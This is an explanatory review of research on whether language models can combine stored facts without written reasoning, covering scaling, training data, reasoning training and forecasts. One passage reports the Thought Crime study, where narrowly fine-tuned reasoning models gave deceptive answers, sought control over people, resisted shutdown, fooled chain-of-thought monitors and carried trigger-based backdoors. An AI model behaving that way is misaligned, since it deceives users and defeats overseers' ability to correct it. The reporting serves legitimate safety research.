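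A model can store a fact and still fail to answer questions about it. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, a model that saw each person's biography in only one form could memorise it word for word and still score 0% on questions about it, even after instruction tuning. The model could answer reliably only if pretraining had presented the facts in varied ways, for example by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its sentences or translating it. Similarly, the fine-tuned chatbot descriptions had no effect until researchers paraphrased them.

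In Part 3.3, models also stored slightly more information per parameter when the wording of the biographies varied than when every biography used the same six sentences in the same order. This happened even though rewording a fact adds tokens without adding information.

Some evidence suggests that this carries over to ordinary text. Nvidia compared collections of web text by training models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of each. The model trained on a collection that language models had partly rewritten scored 3 and 7 points higher on a benchmark average than models trained on two collections without rewriting (Part 4.2). Nvidia had also filtered the text, so rewriting may account for only part of the gain. Still, models with the same number of parameters and training tokens differed by as much as 7 points, so token counts alone can be misleading.

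### The smallest sufficient size

Models store facts more easily than they draw conclusions from them. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked how small a model can be and still draw conclusions as well as any larger one. They generated training data from knowledge graphs, networks of entities joined by labelled links such as "Washington DC, capital of, USA". Some links follow from others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The training data included links of both kinds, and the researchers tested models on unseen links that followed from those in the training data.

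The test combines two abilities from earlier sections. A question names the relation "grandfather" without mentioning fathers. The model has to infer the rule from its training examples, as GPT-3.5 did with the unnamed functions, and then chain the facts. It answers immediately by choosing one of ten entities. Random numbers replace every name so that the wording cannot give the answer away.

The researchers used Llama-style models in 13 sizes, from 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models fitted their training data better. After long training, however, the error on unseen links first fell with size and then rose as the larger models overfitted, memorising the training links at the expense of the rules. When the researchers instead took each model at its best point during training, all models above a certain size matched the best result, and extra parameters brought no further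 improvement.

Longer training lowered this size at first, but it then settled at a value that depended on the data. Graphs with more links, entities or kinds of relation needed larger models, while the number of rules made little difference.

To predict the size, Wang, Tan and colleagues defined a measure of how hard a graph is to search:

graph search entropy = number of entities × (log₂ λ + relation entropy)

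Both terms in the brackets describe a random walk that follows links from entity to entity as unpredictably as the graph allows. The first term measures, in bits, how uncertain the next entity is. λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities link to which, measures how fast the number of possible paths multiplies with each step. The second term, the relation entropy, measures how uncertain the type of link is.

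Suppose a graph has a million entities, each with 16 links to others, all of different kinds. The number of paths multiplies by 16 at every step, so λ is 16 and log₂ λ is 4 bits. The 16 kinds of link are equally likely, which gives another 4 bits. The graph search entropy is therefore 1,000,000 × 8, or 8 million bits.

Across the synthetic graphs, each additional bit of graph search entropy raised the smallest sufficient model size by about 124 parameters, so a parameter supports at most about 0.008 bits. The graph in the example has 8 million bits of entropy and would need about a billion parameters. If its links were of only four equally common kinds, the relation entropy would be 2 bits and the requirement would drop to about 750 million.

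The straight line explained 85% of the variation between synthetic graphs and gave roughly the right size for a real graph of 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities. However, the synthetic graphs had at most 10,000 entities, so the worked example extrapolates the line a hundredfold.

The figure of 0.008 is 250 times smaller than the 2 bits that a parameter can store, but the two figures measure different things. Stored knowledge is the information in the facts, while graph search entropy describes how difficult it is to move among them. The ratio therefore doesn't show how many more parameters reasoning needs than memorization. The paper attributes the gap partly to this difference in measurement and partly to reasoning being harder.

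Two features of the design also limit what the result shows about chaining facts. The nine wrong options were random entities, so a model could eliminate many of them by learning which entities tend to follow a relation, without chaining facts. Random numbers also remove the similarities between related entities that a model can exploit in ordinary text. The researchers therefore expect real text to need fewer parameters than the formula predicts, and they warn that their results do not apply directly to pretraining on large text collections.

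The result changes how to interpret experiments that vary model size. If a model already has enough parameters for its data, a larger one trained on the same data will perform no better, and the flat trend will be due to the data. Nobody has estimated the search entropy of a real pretraining collection, so it is unclear whether the largest models are above or below the threshold.

### The ratio of composed to single facts

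In Wang, Tan and colleagues' experiments, the data set the best score that a model of any size could reach. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, identified a property of the data that matters for chaining. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented entities with 20 facts each, a design that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* later copied. The training data contained single facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and composed facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The researchers varied the ratio between them:

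ratio = composed facts in training ÷ single facts used to make them

With 2,000 entities and a ratio of 7.2, the network had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then it had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly. Its accuracy on these questions kept rising with further training and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

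The researchers explain the improvement by counting the facts the network must store. It can memorise every statement, which means 40,000 single facts and 273,600 composed ones. Or it can store the single facts, plus a second copy in its upper layers of those it needs for the second hop, at most 80,000 in total. Memorising is easier to learn, so the network does that first. But training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which eventually favours the solution that stores less. The difference in storage grows with the ratio of composed to single facts. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made the improvement come sooner.

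At a ratio of 18, the delay disappeared, and the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. That ratio is close to the maximum of about 19, because each single fact leads to an entity with 20 facts of its own, about 19 of which the composed training facts could use. At 18, the training data contained about 95% of all possible combinations. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) reports similar thresholds for networks of this type, with slow generalisation from a ratio of about 3.6 and fast generalisation at up to 18.

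The amount of data mattered much less. When the number of entities changed but the ratio stayed at 9, the network needed about the same number of passes through the data before it could answer new questions. Larger networks took fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way. No change in network size or data volume helped with two-hop questions made from facts that had appeared only on their own, and accuracy on these was still zero after 2 million steps.

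This failure is specific to chains. The same kind of network learned to compare two entities on an attribute, even entities that had never appeared in a training comparison. In a comparison, neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can do both in its lower layers, where every fact is available.

Later work disputes how much the long training contributes. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers that reuse their layers followed the same internal path before grokking as after it. With enough single and composed facts in the training data, a network reached equivalent performance without the long training. This makes the mix of facts in the training data even more important.

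If the same holds for language models, adding more text of the same kind would help with chaining only to the extent that it raises the ratio of combinations to single facts. It may well do so for famous entities, because more text about Mozart eventually mostly repeats single facts already in the training data but can still add new combinations of them. For obscure entities, more text would add new single facts with few combinations. This would explain why models combine well-known facts more readily, although none of these experiments used natural text.

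### More hops

Yao and colleagues measured how much more training data is needed as the chain of facts gets longer. They created two datasets of invented people linked by relations such as "teacher" and "instructor", one with 250 people and 10 relations and the other with 500 people and 20 relations. They trained GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, from scratch on all the individual facts and on a number of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They then tested it on new questions with the same number of hops and counted a task as learned if accuracy exceeded 80%.

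| Hops | Smaller set: training questions needed | Share of all possible questions | Larger set: training questions needed | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 40% | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 16% | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each additional hop multiplies the number of questions needed by 4 to 10. The number of possible questions grows even faster, so the network needs a smaller share of them and generalises more from each example as chains get longer. The numbers of questions needed are upper limits, because the researchers tried only a few amounts of data for each length and none below the two-hop amount.

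The amount of training data needed appears to grow with the number of hops because the number of possible relation sequences grows. With 20 relations, a four-hop question can use any of 20⁴, or 160,000, sequences. When only one relation was allowed in each of the first two positions, the network learned four hops from 20,000 questions, the same number as for two hops.

For the smaller set, Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 medium and large (up to about 770 million parameters), so each model size is paired with each amount of data. The table gives accuracy at the amount of data the smallest model needed and just below it.

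| Model | 3 hops, 8,000 questions | 3 hops, 20,000 questions | 4 hops, 40,000 questions | 4 hops, 80,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 99.9% | 9.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 13.9% | 99.9% | 10.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 22.0% | 100% | 11.0% | 99.6% |

Every model went from failure to near-perfect accuracy when given at most 2.5 times as much training data. Adding parameters barely helped when there was too little data. The result is clear within this range of model sizes, although the medium and large models had only one run each and all the models are tiny by current standards.

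The number of parameters does matter below a minimum, particularly the number of layers. In a preliminary experiment, Yao and colleagues trained shallower networks on the amounts of data that had been enough for the standard 12 layers. On two-hop questions, a network with two layers scored 31% and one with three layers scored 96%. Three-hop questions needed four layers, and four-hop questions needed five to get above 90%. The hidden states of a network that had learned four-hop questions showed why, since it found the bridge entities one after another in successively deeper layers.

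Yao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on depth:

layers ≥ hops ÷ (8 × bits of precision × width × attention heads)

The proof models the network as two parties, one knowing the relations and the other the starting person, who can exchange only a limited number of bits. It assumes that the network's attention pattern does not depend on the starting person. The resulting minimum number of layers grows in proportion to the number of hops, but this bound is far too loose to predict the experimental results. For GPT-2 small, with a width of 768, 12 heads and, say, 16-bit numbers, the formula's denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula allows a single layer to handle a million hops. The evidence that each hop needs roughly one more layer comes from the experiments.

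The order of the training data also made a large difference. When Yao and colleagues taught two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, the network learned four hops on the larger set from 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Including the 132,000 shorter questions, that is less than an eighth of the data. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only modestly. Even with the staged order, the amount of data needed grew with the number of hops.

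These results suggest that the steep drop at four hops in Gemini 3 Pro and the open models could come from too little relevant training data as well as too few layers, since ordinary text contains far fewer four-step connections than two-step ones.

### Which trends belong to parameters and which to exposure

Models with more parameters recall single facts better even when trained on the same text, so some of the rise in raw two-hop scores with model size comes from the added parameters. More parameters also help a model chain facts, but only until the model has enough layers for the number of hops.

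What a model sees in training accounts for more of the differences in whether it can use stored facts than its number of parameters does. This ability depends on varied wording and on practice at combining facts, and larger networks still needed the practice. Changing the training data also weakened the reversal curse, while making GPT-3 larger did not.

The trends in composition rates on natural facts, in inferring unstated patterns and in emergent misalignment remain confounded, because developers changed model size, training text and training methods together from one generation to the next. The chatbot scores are less confounded, because every GPT-3 model received the same fine-tuning documents, although in-context skill probably accounts for part of their rise.

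Researchers could reduce this uncertainty without training new models. Allen-Zhu has released all 16 of his transformers, including models of three sizes trained on a trillion tokens and models of the smallest size trained on two trillion. Testing them on two-hop questions about natural facts that all of them know would show whether the composition rate rises with parameters when the training text is fixed. The largest has only 8 billion parameters, but Llama 3 8B combined facts often enough in Liu and colleagues' test to suggest that a trend would be visible at that size.

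## What instruction tuning and reasoning training change

Two models with the same parameter count and pretraining text can still answer differently because of post-training, which developers also change between generations. Instruction tuning and reasoning training might improve a model's immediate answers, or they might help only when the model writes out steps first. Several studies have measured the effect of written steps directly, but the evidence on immediate answers comes mostly from comparing whole generations of models.

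### What each kind of training optimises

Pretraining lowers the loss on every token of a document. Instruction tuning usually lowers it only on the response:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(response token | request and the response so far)

The sum covers the n tokens of the response. The model learns to give the kind of response that the examples contain, either an answer alone or an answer with the steps that lead to it.

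In reasoning training, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a program checks the answer, and reinforcement learning makes the tokens that led to correct answers more probable. The steps have no target text. Because the model is rewarded for answers that follow written steps, the training does not directly favour better answers given without them. Those answers could still improve as a side effect, for example if the training strengthened recall of single facts.

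To measure how either kind of training changes immediate answers, researchers would have to test the same model before and after it, preventing written steps both times. Many recent models let users switch reasoning on and off, but both modes use the same trained weights. Comparing the modes therefore shows what the written steps add, not what the training did to immediate answers.

Tuned models also tend to write out reasoning steps without being asked. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a reply states Scarlett Johansson's birth year, 1984, before naming the country that hosted that year's Summer Olympics. To prevent this on SOCRATES, they turned the questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences and told tuned models not to reason. Otherwise, a tuned model could seem better at out-of-context reasoning than its base model (the version with pretraining only) just because it had reasoned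 in context.

### Knowledge of the model itself

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai et al., 2024) tested 16 models, including base models and their chat versions, on more than 13,000 questions about what they know of themselves and their situation. Some questions required a model to predict its own behaviour, and others to tell whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. The chat models did better than their base models on these questions but not on tests of general knowledge.

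Each pair shares the same pretraining, so post-training probably caused the difference, but it may simply have added facts. Most pretraining text was written before the model existed, and developers often use post-training to teach a model its name, maker and role as an assistant. A question about "you" is also more ambiguous for a base model, which has no fixed role and continues text by any kind of author. The result is therefore weak evidence that tuning helps a model use facts it already had, and the lack of improvement on general knowledge suggests that it may not.

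### Practising questions before reading new documents

Instruction tuning might also help a model learn from text it is trained on later. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*. They collected Wikipedia articles about 2023, most of whose facts the models had not seen in pretraining, and trained the models on 256 of the articles about films. They then asked short factual questions about those articles, such as who edited *Oppenheimer*. The practice questions came from another 1,720 film articles. The models answered without a chain of thought, and the table shows how often their answers exactly matched the correct ones.

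| Training | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Practice and new articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Practice questions, then new articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Practice questions mixed with their articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the new article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

The third row shows the usual order, with tuning after the documents. Compared with training on the new articles alone, training first on the questions without their articles added only 1 point to the smaller model's score but 8 points to the larger model's. Most of the benefit came from training on questions together with the articles that answer them. The paper's headline gain of 17.8 points is the difference between the third row and a refined version of this method, which raised the smaller model's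 score to 48.1%.

The order of questions and articles mattered even within the mixed training. When the smaller model saw each practice article three times in a row, it scored 38.2% if the questions came before the article and 27.2% if they came after. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model stores a document's facts in a more accessible form if it has already learned how people will ask for them. This fits the earlier finding that varied wording in training makes facts easier to recall.

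Paired practice produced similar gains in the two models, 18 points for the smaller and 21 for the larger. With the article in the prompt, the untrained smaller model scored 72% and the untrained larger one 78%. Training on the new articles alone brought the smaller model to 38% of its in-prompt score and the larger one to 53%. Paired practice raised these shares to 63% and 80%. The larger model therefore lost less when it had to rely on its weights, although it also started with more knowledge of these films.

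Paired practice also transferred to other subjects. After practising on articles from other fields, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% when the practice questions came last. The method also raised the model's score on biographies of invented people from 29.6% to 58.1%.

These experiments measure the effect of tuning directly, but they test only recall of single facts. The tuning was also much narrower than the general training that turns a base model into an assistant, so the results do not show that chat models learn better from new documents than base models.

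### Tuning and the chaining of facts

In experiments that isolate its effect, tuning has done little to help models combine facts. Karmim and colleagues pretrained small models on invented biographies, then included two-hop questions in fine-tuning. Accuracy on new questions rose to only about 8% for one group of people and did not rise at all for people who had never appeared in a two-hop statement. Similarly, Balesni and colleagues included two-hop examples in their training data, but Llama 3 8B did not learn to combine new facts immediately. Both results concern invented facts, and tuning may do more for natural facts that already appeared in many roles in a model's training data.

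Comparisons of released models are harder to interpret. In tests by Khandelwal and Pavlick, the composition rate rose from 28% to 61% across Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. The 405-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned, so tuning could have cancelled a gain from size, or the additional size could have stopped helping.

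The SOCRATES study tested both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, but it used tuned models to compare open models by size, so those comparisons do not isolate the effect of tuning. For reverse questions, Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4, a chat model, and Llama-1 base models, but these differ in much more than tuning.

The clearest matched comparison comes from research on emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code affected DeepSeek-V3.1-Base about half as much as its post-trained version. This suggests that post-training can change how a model generalizes from narrow data, though a model that starts out better aligned also has more room to become misaligned.

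### How written steps replace internal composition

Written steps let a model recall a chain of facts one at a time. For example, it can write down the year Taylor Swift was born before it names that year's prizewinner.

Writing out intermediate steps removes two obstacles that a model faces when it answers immediately. The second lookup starts again from the first layer, and the model reads the intermediate result, such as a year, as an ordinary word. Longer chains need more written steps but no more layers.

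Errors can still build up, because each recall has to be right. If a model recalled each fact correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would correctly answer 96% of two-hop questions and 89% of six-hop questions. That is a much slower decline than ImplicitHop found for immediate answers.

The effect of writing out steps is well established because researchers have tested the same model with and without them. On SOCRATES, GPT-4o combined facts far more often with a chain of thought, and models almost never got a question wrong with written steps if they had answered it correctly without them. Yang and colleagues suspect that the gain comes mainly from writing the bridge entity, though they did not isolate that effect.

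GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so reasoning training is not necessary for this benefit. To estimate what reasoning models add, Khandelwal and Pavlick compared two reasoning models, each allowed up to 2,000 reasoning tokens, with non-reasoning models of the same generation. The table gives composition rates on four tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author.

| Developer | Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model |
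|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 59% | R1: 69% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 51% | o4-mini: 82% |

The reasoning models had different training and also had room to write out steps, so the comparison doesn't show how well they answer immediately. The OpenAI models may also differ in size, and the researchers note that both have extra abilities to use tools.

Surprisingly, R1 still failed on 31% of the questions for which it knew the individual facts. One likely reason is that the prompt gave ten pairs of inputs and answers but usually did not state the relation between them. A model could know the author and the birth year and still infer the wrong relation from the examples. Two of the four tasks also involved arithmetic or translation, so these rates are not directly comparable with the SOCRATES results.

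### Why reasoning also helps with single facts

Reasoning recovers 40–65% of the stored facts that a model trained to think can't recall immediately, even when the question doesn't require combining facts. Calderon and colleagues found that it helps most with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It immediately recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the obscure ones. Thinking added 11 points for popular facts and 20 for obscure ones.

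In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps models recall facts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, sampled up to 100 answers per question, and measured the chance that at least one of k answers was correct. If reasoning only raised the probability of answers the model could already give, its advantage should shrink as k grows, because the model would eventually give those answers without reasoning. Instead the advantage persisted and often widened. On one set of hard questions, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score at some values of k.

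Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning did not benefit more than simple ones, though there were few of them. The researchers summarised the benefit of reasoning as:

effectiveness = Σ k × (onₖ − offₖ) ÷ offₖ, divided by Σ k

Here onₖ and offₖ are the scores with and without reasoning, and k runs from 1 to 100. Effectiveness was lower for the more capable models. Gekhman and colleagues infer that such models are better at using their knowledge without reasoning. However, the measure is relative, so an increase from 20% to 30% counts as a much larger gain than one from 50% to 60%. The comparison also covers only three models from two families, so it is weak evidence that written steps matter less as models grow.

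Part of the gain does not depend on what the model writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The table shows accuracy for a single answer on two sets of factual questions.

| Before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler sentence | 26.2% | 55.4% |
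| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The filler provided about three-quarters of the gain on the first set and seven-eighths on the second. These shares are approximate because the last row comes from a separate analysis in the paper. Writing the filler sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the extra positions helped, not just the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

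When the model could answer many times, filler text helped much less than real reasoning, so the content of the steps matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning and helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

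Gemini 2.5 Flash could not immediately name the tenth king of Nepal, but it reached the right name by listing the kings in order while reasoning. It also answered correctly when the researchers supplied the list without the statement about the tenth king. The related facts apparently made the missing one easier to recall, though the answer still had to come from the model's weights.

This kind of help depends on the model recalling correct facts. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 32% when at least one was false. Much of that gap arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained in comparisons between attempts at the same question.

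Current reasoning training may not make full use of this effect, since developers mostly train on mathematics, code and tool use. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on trivia questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. They concluded that the models did not reason their best by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning on such questions could improve this reasoning. This is direct evidence that reasoning training can improve recall when the model can write before answering.

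### Immediate answers after reasoning training

It is unclear whether reasoning training changes immediate answers. OpenAI's models got worse at immediate recall from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, while Google's Pro models improved. Claude Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5 on two-hop questions. These comparisons are all between model generations, so reasoning training is only one possible cause of the differences.

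Gekhman and colleagues suspect that reasoning training taught models to use filler, but this is also uncertain. DeepSeek V3, which Khandelwal and Pavlick treat as a non-reasoning model, also benefited from filler in tests by Brauer and colleagues, so reasoning training does not seem to be necessary.

Researchers could test this on open models without training anything. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, so researchers could compare the three models on questions that rely on facts all of them can recall, with R1's reasoning left empty. Differences between them would come from post-training, since they have the same parameter count and pretraining.

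### Narrow training of reasoning models

Reasoning before answering does not always stop a model from carrying a habit from narrow training into unrelated questions. *Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, with the chain of thought switched off. When the chain of thought was switched back on and the models were asked about unrelated subjects, they still gave deceptive answers, expressed a wish for control over people and resisted being shut down.

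The written reasoning sometimes revealed the problem, for example when a model wrote out a plan to trick the user. In other cases it gave a harmless-sounding justification for dangerous advice, and automated monitors of the reasoning often missed the problem. The behaviour had spread to new subjects through changes in the weights, and the ability to write out steps did not undo it.

In a related experiment, the models misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. They could often describe the trigger when asked, which resembles GPT-3.5's ability to name an unstated city. Reasoning training evidently does not prevent this kind of out-of-context generalization. The experiments do not show whether it weakens or strengthens the effect, because that would require comparing models that differ only in that training. Results for one reasoning model also may not hold for another,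 since the two Qwen3 sizes differed greatly after medical training.

### Training the steps inside the network

Developers could also train a model to take intermediate steps without writing them in its output. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) divide the input into short chunks. After each chunk, a small added module takes the network's state near the last layer and generates a short thought in words, such as the result of a calculation. A second module compresses the thought into a set of numbers and adds it to the next chunk near the first layer. The result of one lookup can therefore pass through almost the whole network again, as in a looped model.

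The model learns what to think and when from training data made by taking an ordinary chain of thought and attaching each step to the earliest point in the question where a reader could work it out. Most chunks of the question need no thought, so the method is faster than writing a full chain of thought.

Researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer two-hop questions in several ways. The fine-tuning data contained the necessary facts in one test, while the base model had already learned them in the other.

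| Method | Facts in the fine-tuning data | Facts the base model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| Written chain of thought | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| Thinking States | 54.9% | 43.1% |
| Coconut | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| iCoT | 28.8% | 36.3% |

Coconut feeds the network's internal states back to it in place of written reasoning steps, while iCoT gradually removes the written steps during training. Both did much worse than a written chain of thought on the facts from the fine-tuning data. Thinking States matched the written chain of thought on both tests and was about 1.2 times as fast.

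On school mathematics problems, Thinking States scored 42%, compared with 34% for immediate answers and 61% for written reasoning. Many of these problems have the question at the end, so the model may work out the wrong quantity before reaching it. Repeating the question at the start of the problems the model had got wrong raised the overall score to 49%.

Thinking States falls between in-context and out-of-context reasoning. Its reasoning steps never enter the context or the output, so a user sees an immediate answer, but a developer with access to the network can read the steps as words. This would partly address the concern about reasoning that nobody can monitor, if the words reflect how the model reached its answer. The two-hop results come from one small model, so they do not show whether larger models, which already combine more facts internally, would gain as much.

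## Extrapolating the trends to future models

Models have already exceeded two published forecasts of how well they would answer without writing out steps. The first, from 2023, was about a pair of trivia questions. The second, from 2026, was about how long a problem a model can solve in an immediate answer, and a new model exceeded it within months.

### Leo Gao's two questions

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that by 2026 language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. He tested the prediction by posting tasks on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. The easier task was to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

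Manifold's *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought* lists Gao's conditions for the easier question. The model had to be recognisably a transformer and could not write out intermediate steps. Its answer had to be correct at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. Nobody could fine-tune it on similar questions or put worked examples of them in the prompt, but other prompt engineering was allowed. Gao also asked people not to post the answer, in case it ended up in training data.

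Greenblatt tried both questions on the models of late 2025. The prediction was wrong for the easier question, which Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly in all 128 attempts with no worked examples in the prompt. He ran the model at temperature 1, which lets its answers vary, so it would almost certainly also pass at temperature 0.

The result on the harder question is less clear. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never got it right in 128 attempts each. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without them. Greenblatt could not test Gemini at temperature 0, because it then always reasoned before answering, but at 0.3 it was right in all eight of the runs in which it did not reason. His usual prompt for Gemini contained 20 worked examples, which Gao's conditions probably forbid, though he later found a prompt that worked without them. Whether the prediction failed on this question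 depends mostly on whether filler tokens count as fair prompting. Greenblatt thought both questions should resolve as "yes".

Subramani reported in September 2026 that one of Gao's markets was still open and that traders put the chance of "yes" at 68%. He suggested that Gao might not have had time to settle it and that the result is hard to verify. He did not recall convincing evidence that any model before GPT-6 Astra could do the task. Astra came out too late to count, and he was unsure whether a looped network would have met Gao's design condition.

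### Adding facts and chaining them

Two questions are a small sample, so Greenblatt built larger sets of the same kind. In the easier set, the model must recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic number of gold and the age at which Mozart died. In the harder set, it must name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum.

| Model | Sum of two facts | Element whose atomic number is the sum |
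|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 89.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with the question repeated five times | 85.7% | 7.3% |

The two models score almost the same on adding two facts but very differently on the harder set. A model can look up both facts at the same time because neither lookup depends on the other. Naming the element requires another lookup, which cannot start until the model has the sum. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of Greenblatt's single-fact questions correctly, so it hardly ever lacks the facts. The harder set also differs slightly in leaving out atomic numbers as addends, but the extra dependent step is the most likely reason for the drop.

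Greenblatt also asked models to add more than two facts. They did better at this than at chaining the same number of facts, though the difference was smaller than he expected. On sums of six facts, where a typical total was 288, Gemini's answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time. Its wrong answers tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes skipped a number.

Gao's rule against worked examples would not have changed much. Even without them, repeating the question five times raised Opus 4.5's score on the easier set from 64.7% to 84.7%. By the end of 2025, the best models could usually add two remembered numbers, but most still failed when the task required another lookup that depended on an earlier result. A forecast about "combining facts" therefore has to specify which kind of combination it means.

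### The length of problem a model can solve at once

Time horizons try to put many kinds of task on a single scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of problem, measured by how long a person would need, that it solves half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates this for immediate answers on 37 sets of tasks from the earlier Think Fast project, including mathematics, puzzles and code. The method fits a curve to the success rates. With the slopes the post reports, the curve works out to:

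odds of success = (h ÷ t)^s

Here t is the time a person needs for the problem, h is the model's horizon, and s measures how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, which is a success rate of 50%.

For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, the horizon was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under a minute to 62 minutes. For Astra, the fit to the 31 sets with short answers gives 2.5 hours, but this estimate is unreliable. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, and the collection has few long problems, so the curve is almost flat (s is 0.276). A problem ten times as long reduces the odds of success by a factor of only 1.9, so a small change in the scores changes the horizon a lot. If Astra's odds of success were half as good at every length, its horizon would drop to about 12 minutes.

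To get a more sensible number, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon was then 19 minutes. When they instead left out the sets that Astra had mastered, it was about 9 minutes. Overall, they estimate that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

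A commenter on the post objected that Astra might well solve about half of new problems that take 2 to 4 hours, and concluded only that the horizon, if there is one, is above 8 minutes. The estimate does depend on the choice of imaginary problems, since using three imaginary sets instead of ten raises the median from 21 to 39 minutes. The length of problem that Astra solves 80% of the time is a steadier measure, at 1.0 minute without the imaginary sets and 1.5 minutes with them.

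Even the low end of these estimates is above the earlier forecast. Think Fast used data up to April 2026, and its median prediction was that horizons for immediate answers could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Subramani likewise recalled horizons of 2 to 3 minutes that doubled about once a year. At that rate, horizons would take more than two years to grow from 3 minutes to 15, and almost four to reach 40. Astra made this jump about five months after the last of the data. Some of the jump may be measurement error, since GPT-5.5's interval is so wide, but the UK's AI Security Institute also found a large jump on mathematics problems.

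A model's horizon on one kind of task is also a poor guide to its horizon on another. The institute put Astra's horizon on mathematics at about 30 minutes. Yet Subramani thinks that someone who knew the relevant facts could answer, in less than two minutes, the multi-hop questions that Astra gets wrong. The researchers could estimate separate horizons for 16 task sets, and these ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles to 2.6 hours, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes. The median understates Astra's overall ability because it leaves out everything the model had mastered, but the variation between task sets is real.

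### A line through two scores

Greenblatt's two-hop and three-hop questions allow a simple forecast for chains of remembered facts. Because a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, it makes sense to extrapolate the log-odds, which have no such limits:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions, a log-odds of −2.23. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 60%, a log-odds of 0.41. The log-odds rose by 2.64 in 32 months, or about 0.08 a month, so the odds of a correct answer doubled every eight and a half months. At the same rate, a model would reach 90%, a log-odds of 2.20, about 22 months later, in September 2027.

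For three hops, the scores are 3.9% and 34%. The log-odds rose from −3.20 to −0.66, at almost the same monthly rate, and the extrapolated line reaches 90% around November 2028.

The calculation assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. Opus 4.5 scored 96.8% on the dataset when it could reason first, and Greenblatt treats that as the practical ceiling. Fitting the two-hop line to that ceiling moves the date from September to December 2027, so this assumption has little effect on the date, though others have a large one.

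| Hops | Earlier score | Later score | Date of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | GPT-4, 9.7% | Gemini 3 Pro with filler, 60% | September 2027 |
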